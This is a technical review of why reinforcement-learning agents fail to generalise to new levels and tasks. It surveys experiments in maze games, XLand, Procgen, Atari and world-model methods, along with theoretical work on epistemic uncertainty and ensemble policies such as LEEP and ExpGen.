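Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games based on earlier experiments. They used PPO with a network similar to Langosco's and generated new levels for every batch, so agents could not succeed by memorising levels. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained the ordinary way learned the shortcut until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was also about 10% in the game with keys and chests. In the third game, the cheese normally lay on a dish,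 and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to prevent the shortcut.

The team then changed how often the agent met the informative levels. They used a quantity called regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return that the current policy gets there:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c)$$

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. If a program keeps replaying the levels with the highest regret, rare levels with moved cheese become common in training. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of this method prevented the failure when just 1% of the generator's levels had the cheese elsewhere. The best version also edited levels to make similar ones, and calculated the highest possible return exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero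 share tested, down to 0.001%.

These results come close to separating a missing incentive from missing information. In the corner game, ordinary training at 1% did include levels that showed which goal mattered, and the agent received reward for reaching the cheese in them. The information was there, but ignoring it cost very little. Making those levels more frequent fixed the failure with the same network and the same rule for updating it. (It also gave the agent more practice on them, so the separation isn't perfect.)

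The method had two weaknesses. First, the best possible return usually can't be calculated, so a program has to estimate it from the best attempt so far. In the keys-and-chests game, agents rarely achieved a high return in the levels that mattered, so the estimates were poor, and one version of the method did worse than ordinary training. Second, if the generator never moves the cheese, replaying levels can't help, and editing them can help only if someone has written an editor that can move the cheese.

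*CoinRun* also describes an agent called ACE, which trained on ordinary levels and then continued learning on levels with moved coins, where it received no reward information. It ended up going for the coin, so seeing the new levels was apparently enough for ACE. But ACE also uses a different learning algorithm, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary agent could have done the same with those levels.

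### XLand

Unlike these experiments, which varied one feature at a time, DeepMind's XLand project varied many at once to see how far an agent could then go beyond its training. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built a program that assembles three-dimensional landscapes from tiles and places cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in them. Up to three players move around, each with a gadget that can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or player for three seconds.

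The program also generates the goals. It starts from simple statements about objects, players and floors, such as "the purple sphere is near the black cube" or "I can see my opponent", and combines them using "and", "or" and "not". Episodes last 900 time steps, and a player earns a point for each step in which its goal is true. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see its opponent, and the other's is to stay unseen. Unlike an Atari agent, an XLand agent receives its goal as an input, which specifies what to do even in a game the agent has never played.

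After the final agent had trained on about 700,000 games, Stooke and colleagues tested it on 1,678 held-out combinations of a world and a game, each with seven different sets of other players. It earned some reward in 95% of these tasks, and the rest turned out to be impossible even for a person. Earning some reward is a low bar, since one rewarded time step out of 900 is enough. Most of these tests were also in-distribution, because the same kind of program generated both them and the training tasks.

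The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, many with features that the generator rarely or never produced. The agent averaged 585 points on these, or 65% of the 900-point maximum, though even a perfect player would score slightly below 900. Its behaviour on some of the individual tasks is more informative about transfer than this average.

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | The game itself | Usually brought the opponent's cube back to its base |
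| Goal replaced partway through an episode | In training, goals never changed during an episode | Scored almost the same as after a fresh start |
| Object on a high floor with no ramp | In training, a ramp always led up | Made a ramp from a slab in a recorded example |
| Several high floors with no ramps | As above, but needing more than one ramp | Failed |
| Object on the far side of a chasm | In training, there was always a way out | Fell in and stayed there |
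| Leading a player who follows the agent to a particular floor | The follower's behaviour | Failed |

The replaced goal and the ramp appear to be exceptions to the rule that agents fail on features that never varied in training. The ramp is weak evidence, because the agent was throwing objects around when a slab happened to land against the upper floor. The agent sensibly froze the slab in place and walked up, but it didn't manage this when it needed several ramps.

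The test that replaced the goal is better evidence, since Stooke and colleagues ran it on 500 tasks. But the architecture probably made the change easy to handle. The agent's memory stores observations without any input from the goal, and a separate attention module picks out what matters for the current goal. When the goal changes, the memory holds nothing about the old goal that the agent has to unlearn. Training had not rewarded the agent for coping with such changes, so a well-chosen architecture seems to have provided transfer without an incentive.

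The chasm is a clearer case of a missing incentive. In training, an agent could walk off any edge and find its way back, so it got no extra reward for being cautious.

On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, about 30 minutes of extra training per task raised the agent's reward from 39% to 77% of the maximum. Agents trained from scratch for the same time earned 9% and got no reward in most tasks. The extra training also taught the agent to lead its follower to the right floor in an easy version of that task. Its original training had therefore taught it a good deal that it could reuse, even where it failed zero-shot.

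These skills depended on the choice of training tasks as well as their variety. A random task was usually too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so a program chose tasks on which the agent already did better than random play but could still improve. The researchers removed components one after another. Replacing the attention module with a simpler network reduced performance by about 30%, and later removing the task-selection program reduced it by about 65%. In an early stage of training, an agent with neither task selection nor a special reward for exploration learned no meaningful policy. All these versions had an incentive to generalise, but the agent could not make use of it without help.

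### Shah's predictions about XLand

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah used the rule about varied features to predict where XLand's agents would fail. Shah predicted that they would not cope with goals that the goal language cannot express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", or work in any environment outside XLand that did not look very similar to it. Shah thought the agents had learned general strategies for a particular class of XLand games rather than how to solve problems in general.

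The pyramid example is a poor one because XLand's test worlds contain one black, one purple and one yellow pyramid, so three "near" statements joined by "and" would express the goal. A better example would be a goal with an order in time, such as touching the sphere and then the cube, because XLand's statements describe only the present moment. But an agent that cannot be given such a goal would fail for lack of information, however well it generalises. Shah concedes that the prediction is in some sense obvious.

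Later work extended XLand without really testing either prediction. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team added rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them. The game can hide these rules from the player. The extended version, XLand 2.0, has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

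The team's agent, AdA, attempts each task several times, in trials of 10 to 40 seconds. Its weights stay fixed but its memory carries over from one trial to the next, so it can discover the rules by experimenting and then use them. In training, AdA earned reward for doing this on a huge variety of tasks. It could then work out hidden rules in held-out tasks within minutes, about as fast as people who had practised in XLand. This strongly supports the "if" half of Shah's rule, that varying a feature is enough.

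But AdA also needed the right kind of memory. The team found that networks that used attention to look back over earlier experience could adapt in this way, while ordinary recurrent networks could not. The incentive was necessary for AdA's success, but not enough with every architecture.

AdA trained and played only in XLand 2.0, with goals from the same kind of language as before. *Kinetix* (2024) took a similar approach in a two-dimensional physics simulator, where agents trained on tens of millions of generated tasks. The agents could solve some unseen tasks that people had designed in the same simulator, and training them further on a difficult task worked much better than starting from scratch. These projects show that training on varied tasks can produce transfer across a very large space of tasks, but they do not test Shah's prediction about other environments. To test it, someone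 would have to connect a trained XLand agent to a different three-dimensional game with compatible controls and give it goals in a form it could process.

### From one Atari game to another

A new Atari game is a bigger change than a new XLand task, because the objects, the rules and the effects of the buttons can all differ. In 2022, researchers trained two systems, each a single network, on many Atari games and then tested them on games held out of training. Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned 41 games from recordings of play. After further training on a small amount of data from each of five other games, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same data. DeepMind's Gato learned hundreds of tasks, including many Atari games, but this did not help it learn the held-out game Boxing.

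These results conflict less than they seem to, because one held-out game is a very small sample. They also don't measure zero-shot transfer, because both systems trained on the new games before the test. Both systems learned from recordings instead of by trial and error, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning.

A few dozen Atari games are probably too few to reward an agent for learning to play games in general. Even 100 CoinRun levels, which all share the same rules and controls, were too few for good transfer, and Atari games have much less in common.

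The number of games matters less than whether a network can do well by treating each one separately. A single screen is enough to tell Pong from Space Invaders, so a large network can recognise the game and use a different policy for each, as it could with the hundred wallpapered corridors. Sharing knowledge between games might speed up training or save capacity, but the network doesn't need to do so to get the highest possible return.

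A stronger incentive would require so many games that the agent rarely met the same one twice. XLand came close to this by generating its games. The IPR-1 tests also support this for Atari-like games, though their diminishing gains suggest that further transfer may require many more games.

A zero-shot test on a new Atari game would be unfair even if the agent had trained on enough games, because the screen may not show which objects are worth points or what the fire button does. People have the same difficulty when an experimenter hides the familiar cues, and have to learn by trying. A fairer test would let the agent play the new game for a few minutes with its weights fixed, as AdA does in XLand. If an agent had practised this on thousands of games and still learned nothing in those few minutes, that would be much stronger evidence of a limit than Gato's result on Boxing.

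## Change the learner and keep the training levels fixed

If agents transfer poorly only because nothing rewards them for doing better, changing the network or learning algorithm should make little difference to transfer while the levels and rewards stay the same. Two results count against this prediction. The IMPALA network generalised better than the smaller Nature network in CoinRun, and Atari agents coped better with altered games when they received object positions relative to the player.

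Those comparisons changed the network or its input. The learning algorithm may also contribute to poor transfer, and several studies point to one part of it, the value function.

### How far one update spreads

Temporal-difference learning moves each value estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. Because the network being trained also produces the next-state estimate, the targets shift as its weights change, unlike the fixed targets in supervised learning.

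Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, investigated whether this makes networks generalise less well. They measured interference, which is the effect of an update at one state on the error at another. For states $x$ and $y$ it is

$$\rho_{x,y} = \delta_x\,\delta_y\;\nabla_\theta V(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta V(y)$$

where $\delta$ is the prediction error at each state and the last part measures how far the two estimates depend on the same weights. Despite the name, interference can be helpful. If $\rho$ is positive, a small update at $x$ also reduces the error at $y$, and if it is negative, the update makes $y$ worse. In a lookup table every state has its own entry, so $\rho$ is zero for any two different states and nothing learned about one carries over to another. The Brute's tree had the same defect.

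An example from the paper shows how updates in temporal-difference learning can interfere with one another. Six states follow one another, with no rewards and no discounting, and the network can only move all six estimates up or down together. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each is 1 below the next, so an update that raises one improves the others too. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so any update that improves half the estimates makes the other half worse. Bengio and colleagues suspect that such conflicts push networks towards treating each state separately.

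They looked for this effect in Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest. They recorded a fully trained agent playing and trained new networks to estimate values from the recordings. Some networks learned from fixed targets, as in supervised learning, while others used Q-learning, the temporal-difference rule behind DQN. After each update, they measured how the error changed on screens up to 30 steps earlier or later.

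With fixed targets, an update at one screen usually reduced the error on screens up to about 10 steps away. With Q-learning, the benefit was more than ten times smaller and faded faster, and with some optimisers the update slightly increased the error. All the methods learned from the same recordings, so differences in exploration can't explain this. One of the fixed-target methods used the same one-step formula as Q-learning, except that it took the value of the next state from the finished agent. It behaved like ordinary supervised learning, which suggests that the moving targets cause the difference, rather than the formula.

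*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly found that networks trained by temporal differences update much like a lookup table, while in networks trained by policy gradients, an update at one state has a larger effect on the policy at others. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network needs some of this interference between states to extrapolate at all, but may extrapolate wrongly if it has a lot.

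Generalising between neighbouring screens of one game is also different from generalising to new levels. To measure the generalisation gap directly, Bengio and colleagues built a game in which the agent sees a small patch of a picture, can move the patch to uncover more, and has 20 steps to classify the picture. Once there were enough training pictures, value-based agents with less interference tended to have larger gaps, whereas in ordinary image classification less interference went with smaller gaps. But the size of the gap depended mostly on the number of training pictures, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 for the value-based agents. So even in the study that provides the best case against temporal-difference learning, the variety of the training data mattered more than the learning method.

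### Value estimates that single out levels

PPO trains a value estimate alongside its policy, and the two usually share most of one network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this sharing leads the policy to memorise levels.

"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" gives an example from the Procgen game Ninja, where the goal is always to the right and is worth 10 points. Two levels start with the same arrangement of bombs and platforms but different backgrounds. The right move is the same in both, yet a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a discount factor of 0.999, the opening screens therefore have values of 9.76 and 9.51. The visible layout doesn't show how long a level is, so the network can get both values right only by recognising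 the level, for example from its background. The policy uses the same features, so it may come to depend on backgrounds that mean nothing in other levels.

In one Ninja level, the value estimates of an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly during the episode, so its network must have used some signal of how many steps remained. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such pattern, and that agent played new levels better despite predicting values less accurately.

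Putting the value estimate in a separate network sounds like the obvious fix, but earlier experiments had found that agents then learned far less even on their training levels. The policy's own gradient is too noisy to train a good visual system quickly. Raileanu and Fergus therefore had the policy network predict the *advantage* of each action instead:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ compared with what the policy would normally get. Moving right should have about the same advantage at the start of both Ninja levels, however long they are. The full method, IDAAC, also penalises the policy network if its features reveal which of two screens came earlier in an episode.

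Each method trained on 200 levels per game for 25 million steps, and scores are averaged over ten runs. The table compares IDAAC with PPO and with PPG, which won the Procgen competition. Like IDAAC, PPG uses separate policy and value networks, but it periodically trains the policy network to predict values. Each cell gives the score on training levels, then on unseen levels.

| Game | PPO | PPG | IDAAC |
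|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 → 3.7 | 19.9 → 11.2 | 21.8 → 18.5 |
| Climber | 6.9 → 5.6 | 10.2 → 2.8 | 10.2 → 8.3 |
| Plunder | 6.1 → 5.2 | 16.4 → 14.3 | 24.6 → 23.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 → 24.9 | 49.6 → 47.2 | 38.6 → 37.0 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.7 → 5.1 | 9.5 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 5.0 |
| Maze | 9.1 → 5.5 | 9.0 → 5.1 | 6.4 → 5.6 |

Across all 16 games, IDAAC scored 32% more than PPO on training levels and 64% more on unseen ones. Without the penalty on screen order, it scored 62% more than PPO on unseen levels, so the penalty contributed little.

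Climber is the most informative game here. PPG and IDAAC earned the same score on the same training levels, but IDAAC scored three times as much on unseen ones, so a difference in training reward can't explain the result. A smaller gap between training and unseen levels doesn't always mean better transfer. In Maze, IDAAC cut the gap from 3.6 points to 0.8, but almost entirely by playing worse in training. In StarPilot and CaveFlyer, PPG did better than IDAAC on unseen levels, so keeping values out of the policy network isn't always the best choice.

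Raileanu and Fergus also tried a version that kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. In most of the 16 games it did worse on unseen levels, as their explanation predicts, though it also did worse on the training levels. In CaveFlyer and Maze it made little difference. They also report that PPO agents with larger value errors generalised better. This is weaker evidence, because the agents were trained on different numbers of levels, which could have caused both the larger errors and the better generalisation.

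The finding complicates the missing-incentive explanation. The game's reward gave the agent no reason to tell levels apart, but PPO's training loss did, because it penalised inaccurate value estimates. Irie and Lake, who trace such failures to the training objective, could fairly call this a bad incentive. But the incentive comes from the algorithm, so a designer could not remove it by rewarding the right behaviour in the game. Training on more levels weakens it by making each level harder to recognise.

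### The same recordings for every learner

A better algorithm may also gather better data. An agent that gets further into its training levels sees more of them, so its success on unseen levels could come from wider experience rather than from how it learns.

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by training networks offline, using only recorded play. For each Procgen game, every method learned from the same million steps of skilled play, recorded from a PPO agent that had trained on 200 levels.

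The simplest method was imitation, in which a network learns to predict the action the PPO agent took on each screen. The Decision Transformer, which Jang had proposed as an alternative to standard reinforcement learning, also imitates, but its input includes recent screens, recent actions and a target return. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the values of the recorded actions and favours those with the highest estimates. Scores are again given for training levels first, then for unseen ones.

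| Game | Imitation | Decision Transformer | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.4 → 7.9 | 11.4 → 1.5 | 8.5 → 1.7 |
| Climber | 8.3 → 4.9 | 8.0 → 3.6 | 5.2 → 2.3 |
| Maze | 9.0 → 4.5 | 8.7 → 3.9 | 7.5 → 2.7 |
| FruitBot | 27.4 → 21.2 | 23.5 → 13.6 | 27.5 → 25.2 |
| StarPilot | 20.9 → 17.7 | 14.4 → 10.7 | 24.1 → 22.9 |

Of the six offline methods in the study, plain imitation did best on unseen levels in 12 of the 16 games. In Miner, imitation and the Decision Transformer had similar scores on the training levels, but imitation scored five times as high on unseen levels. So learners trained on identical data can still perform very differently on unseen levels.

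The results don't consistently count against value learning, though. The Decision Transformer learns no value function in the usual sense and still failed in Miner. In FruitBot, IQL matched imitation learning on the training levels and beat it on unseen ones. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* also found that how a method turns values into a policy often matters more than how it learns them.

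When the recordings mixed skilled play with play by a PPO agent half as good, imitation still scored best on unseen levels. The average gap between training and unseen levels was similar for all the methods, so imitation's advantage came from learning the training levels better. Mediratta and colleagues checked their implementations of the other methods by training and testing on a single level. With mixed recordings, the value-based methods matched or beat imitation in most games. They had trouble only when trained on many levels at once, which researchers had seldom tried with these methods.

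Variety helped every method. When the million steps came from up to 100,000 levels instead of 200, scores on unseen levels rose considerably while training scores hardly changed. Ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels brought only a slight improvement. (The researchers trained a new PPO agent for each number of levels, so recordings from more levels also showed more general play. Some of the benefit may come from having a better example to copy.)

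On average, every offline method did worse on unseen levels than the PPO agent that had supplied the recordings. When the networks trained on episodes from PPO's learning history, including its mistakes, they did badly even on the training levels. Perhaps an agent needs to try things and see the results of its own errors, which recordings don't allow.

### A limit that more training does not remove

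All these learners improved with more levels or a better algorithm, so none of them had reached a fundamental limit. A clearer case of such a limit comes from supervised learning. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reports that some networks trained on short strings of symbols failed on longer ones, however much they trained.

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the kind of memory they require. To tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, a machine has to remember only one bit, however long the string is. Reversing a string requires storing all of it, so a network with a fixed amount of memory can reverse strings only up to some length. On the harder tasks, networks needed an added memory structure to generalise, such as a stack, which returns symbols in the reverse of the order they were stored.

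Training on longer strings might raise the length at which a network breaks down, but the network would still fail beyond that length, whereas a stack provides a method that works at any length. Lake and Baroni's transformer had a similar weakness with outputs longer than any in training.

Even this limit depends partly on which solution training produces. Recurrent networks and transformers can carry out any computation that a computer can, given idealised conditions such as unlimited precision. Real networks lack those conditions, and training may not produce the right solution even where one exists.

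It is unclear how often game agents run into such a limit. Most Procgen games need little memory, so the limit can hardly explain why an agent fails in a new level of about the same size. It is more likely to appear in a maze much larger than any in training.

### World models and built-in structure

MuZero learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and uses it to search through possible moves before acting. This could help with transfer because the rules of a game stay the same from level to level, even when the best route changes.

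*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested a MuZero agent on new Procgen levels and on new tasks in Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark. Planning helped on the new levels, especially when the agent also trained to predict future observations. The same techniques did not reliably help on the new tasks, where the goal changed.

*Equivariant MuZero* added knowledge about symmetry. If someone rotates a maze by a quarter turn, the best move rotates with it, so "up" becomes "right". A network $f$ is equivariant if it always respects this:

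$$f(g \cdot s) = g \cdot f(s)$$

where $g$ is the rotation and $s$ the state. The paper proves that if all of MuZero's networks have this property, so does its final choice of action. The agents trained on a set of mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and in Procgen's Chaser, and then played unseen rotated mazes. The built-in symmetry improved their performance, and it still helped when only some of the networks obeyed it strictly.

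The ordinary agent and the equivariant one had the same incentive, since training rewarded neither for handling rotated mazes. The improvement came from the architecture and from a person's knowledge that rotation doesn't matter in these games. The same symmetry would be wrong in CoinRun, where gravity pulls the character down.

In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) show how much can depend on such choices. They trained two kinds of world model in one room of a small grid world and tested them in three other rooms without further training. An agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, and the rules were the same in every room. The models only had to predict the result of each action.

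The researchers tried three ways of describing the agent's situation. Prediction errors grew in the unseen rooms when the description gave the agent's map coordinates and direction. They stayed much more stable when it gave the agent's direction and the distance to the nearest obstacle on each side. Combining all of this information produced results in between.

The unseen rooms also had different layouts, and coordinates don't show where new obstacles are. So the researchers ran a cleaner test in which they moved the original room, obstacles included, to another part of the map. The coordinate-based models still got worse the farther the room was moved.

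The combined description includes everything a model needs to predict well in any room, but adding coordinates still made transfer worse. As in the corridor with coloured walls, training in one room did not favour the cue that would work elsewhere. The distance-based description worked because it left out the coordinates, and Mesbah and Wu call it an optimistic reference because they designed it to ignore location. They measured only prediction errors, not how well an agent would act, and they didn't try training in several rooms, which might have been enough to teach the models to ignore coordinates.

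### VIGOR and changes in appearance

A world model can also make an agent more fragile. TD-MPC2, a widely used method, turns each image into a list of numbers, predicts how those numbers will change over the next few steps, and uses the predictions to plan its actions. If an unfamiliar background distorts the first list, the error affects every later prediction.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, tried to stop this at both stages. During training, their program shifts all the images slightly and overlays unrelated pictures on half of them. The world model must then predict the same future from a heavily altered image as it would from a mildly altered one:

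$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\,d(z_t, a_t) - z^{\text{mild}}_{t+1}\,\big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of numbers for the current image, which may be heavily altered, $d$ is the world model's prediction after action $a_t$, and $z^{\text{mild}}_{t+1}$ is the list for the next image with only the slight shift. A second loss keeps the lists for the mildly and heavily altered versions of the same image close together.

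All the agents trained in clean surroundings. The researchers then tested them under seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds and lighting, on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite. The table gives average returns.

| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |
| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| DreamerV3, another world-model method | 635 | 64 |
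| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | 768 | 98 |
| SRM, the best earlier method, without a world model | 752 | 92 |

Plain TD-MPC2 came last among the methods tested on both sets of tasks, so its world model did not prevent poor transfer. VIGOR more than tripled TD-MPC2's return in Robosuite without changing the environment or the reward.

The overlaid pictures also add variety, so this changes more than the learner. Tests on two tasks from each set help to separate the effects. Removing both special losses cut VIGOR's return to 76% in the Control Suite and 33% in Robosuite. In the Control Suite, applying only the heavy alteration to every image was even worse, at 48%. Visual variety was therefore not enough, and too much of it hindered learning.

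Park and colleagues found that VIGOR also worked well with two other kinds of heavy alteration, and they conclude that consistency matters more than the choice of alteration. This conclusion is fair for changes of appearance, but rotating the camera remained difficult, and none of the three alterations imitates a new viewpoint. This fits Shah's rule that agents cope with the features that varied in training, although here a program varied the images while the levels stayed the same.

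### Experience supplied by the designer

A built-in bias can substitute for missing experience. A network designed to respect rotation can learn from one maze much as if it had trained on all four rotated versions. VIGOR's designers knew that backgrounds don't matter to a robot opening a door, and Mesbah and Wu knew that location doesn't matter to how an agent turns. Someone who blames missing incentives could say that such agents transfer better because people have given them what they would otherwise have learned through practice.

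Giving an ordinary network the equivalent experience, such as mazes in every rotation, would test whether the equivariant network's built-in symmetry only saves data. If the ordinary network still did worse, the architecture would be contributing something that the extra training didn't provide. The CoinRun results suggest that more training levels can make up for much of an architecture's advantage but not always all of it, since they brought the Nature network close to the IMPALA network but left it slightly behind.

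Changes that require no knowledge of the game are better evidence of a fault in the learner. IDAAC's penalty on screen order is a borderline case because, as Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge, it suits games with a goal, a partly hidden layout and levels of different lengths. But most of IDAAC's gain came from having the policy network predict advantages instead of values. That change gave the agent no information about the fish in BigFish or the platforms in Climber, but it greatly improved performance on unseen levels of both games.

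## Work out what the training levels leave undetermined

In Maze, however, IDAAC scored about the same as PPO on unseen levels. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so each image contains the information needed to find the route. But many rules for choosing moves from these images fit all 200 training mazes and give different moves in a new one, so a learner can't determine which rule is right from the training mazes alone.

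In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) worked out how an agent should act when training leaves it unsure in this way. They found that a policy can be optimal on the training levels and still do very badly on new levels from the same generator.

### An image-guessing game

Their simplest example is a game made from FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes with ten possible labels. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and has to guess again about the same picture, up to 20 times.

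Suppose that the agent sees a new picture and its training justifies a belief of 0.7 that it shows a T-shirt, 0.2 that it shows a coat and 0.1 that it shows a dress. If it always repeats the likeliest label, it has a 0.3 chance of being wrong 20 times in a row:

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-20) = -6.0$$

If it tries the labels in order of likelihood, it makes at most two mistakes:

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.4$$

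Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to label 10,000 pictures, and it learned to repeat its guesses. They had given it a record of every label tried on every training picture, so poor exploration was not the cause. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and with one that worked by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on new ones.

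Training on known pictures can't teach elimination, because an agent that has learned the labels is right the first time and never needs a second guess. Repeating and eliminating both earn 0, so they tie, like the policies in the one-level corridor. Early in training the agent makes mistakes, but it can stop making them by learning the right label for each picture. DQN also chooses its action from the current state alone, and the picture looks the same after a wrong guess, so the agent repeats its answer.

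An agent without memory could still do better by randomizing its guesses. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with no limit on guesses, its best policy is to guess each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that label. In the example, this means guessing T-shirt 52% of the time, coat 28% and dress 20%.

| Policy on the new picture | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest label | −6.0 |
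| Pick one of the three labels at random each time | −2.0 |
| Pick at random, in proportion to the square roots | −1.6 |
| Try the labels in order | −0.4 |
| Know the label | 0 |

The repeating agent falls 6 points short of a perfect score, but only 0.4 of that is unavoidable without knowing the label. It could recover 4.4 points by randomising well, and another 1.2 with a memory of what it has already tried. Most of the loss therefore comes from handling uncertainty badly, and training gave the agent no incentive to learn to handle it well.

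### How a visible game becomes partly hidden

A decision process is partially observable if the agent can't see everything that affects what happens next, as in a card game. The guessing game is fully observable in this sense, because the picture determines the label. But the agent doesn't know the true rule that connects pictures to labels, and Ghosh and colleagues treat that rule as a hidden part of the situation.

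Let $D$ be everything the agent observed in training, and let $M$ be one complete environment that could have produced $D$. $M$ covers all levels, including those the agent has never seen. In the guessing game, each $M$ labels every possible picture and agrees with the 10,000 known labels. $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of each $M$ after training.

The *epistemic* partially observable decision process ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge) draws one $M$ from this distribution at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent sees only $s$. The next state and the reward follow the rules of whichever environment was drawn:

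$$T\big((M',s') \mid (M,s),a\big) = \mathbf{1}[M'=M]\;T_M(s' \mid s,a), \qquad r\big((M,s),a\big) = r_M(s,a)$$

Here $T_M$ gives the probabilities of the next state in $M$, and $\mathbf{1}[M'=M]$ is 1 if the environment stays the same and 0 otherwise. A policy's return in this process is its average over all the candidates:

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

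Ghosh and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{po}}$ equals the policy's expected return at test time if the agent's prior beliefs were correct. So the policy that maximises $J_{\text{po}}$ is the best any learner could find from the same evidence and prior beliefs. Ordinary training instead maximises the return on the training levels, as if no other candidate existed.

The proviso about prior beliefs is a major one, because nobody knows the correct ones for Procgen. Prior beliefs also help explain why people do well in unfamiliar games, because someone who knows what doors and keys are for can rule out most of the candidates before the game begins.

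### When training penalises the better policy

In the guessing game, the good policy and the bad one earn the same reward in training. In another of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, the bad policy earns more. A robot zookeeper has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. If it trains on only a few zoos, it can learn to read all their maps perfectly, so using the map earns more reward than looking through windows. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows. With enough training zoos, its map reading would improve until the map became the better choice there too.

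The best policy under uncertainty can even consist of actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely and the agent has three actions. The first action earns 1 point in environment A and loses 2 in B, the second does the reverse, and the third earns nothing in either. An agent without memory should always choose the third, because each of the others loses half a point on average. But an agent that remembers its rewards should try one of the first two actions once and then stick with whichever of them earns a point.

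Adding randomness to the agent's actions is a common remedy, and it helped in CoinRun, but it can fail badly because the agent should act randomly only where it is unsure. For example, an agent might face 20 forks in a row, with the goal at the end of either the all-left or the all-right path. A good memoryless agent picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps to it, so it succeeds on half its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, it would succeed on only about 7%.

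### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

Nobody can compute $P(M \mid D)$ for a game played from images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with several policies. Their method, LEEP, draws four overlapping random samples from the training levels and trains one PPO policy on each. A penalty discourages each policy from straying far from the combined policy, which is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

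If all four policies give left a high probability, the combined policy goes left. If some strongly favor left and others right, it chooses between the two at random. The random choice can free a stuck agent. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Ghosh (2021) describes maze agents that run into a wall and then repeat the move forever.

With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on unseen mazes fell during training to below that of its untrained starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Training four policies without the penalty helped less than LEEP did.

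But random moves are a slow way to search a maze. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, 2023) trained a policy purely to explore. It earned reward for reaching screens unlike those it had seen earlier in the episode, and nothing for finding the cheese. After training on 200 mazes, its exploration score was 1.7% lower on unseen mazes than on the training mazes, while the score of an agent trained to find the cheese was 38.8% lower. Exploring well requires much the same behaviour in every maze, such as following a wall, but the quickest route to the cheese is different each time.

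Their full method, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten policies trained on the game's own reward. In Maze, the agent takes an action if at least six of the ten policies choose it. Otherwise, it explores for a few steps and checks again. The required number varies between games. In StarPilot it is one, so the agent effectively never explores.

The table gives scores on the 200 training levels and then on unseen ones. The scores for blind play come from Procgen's standard baselines.

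| Game | Blind play | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 9.1 → 5.6 | 9.4 → 6.6 | 9.6 → 8.3 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 6.1 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.5 | 9.4 → 7.4 |
| Jumper | 3 | 8.6 → 5.8 | 5.7 → 5.4 | 7.9 → 6.7 |
| Miner | 1.5 | 11.3 → 7.8 | 1.9 → 1.1 | 9.0 → 8.0 |
| BigFish | 1 | 8.9 → 2.9 | 8.9 → 4.9 | 7.0 → 6.0 |
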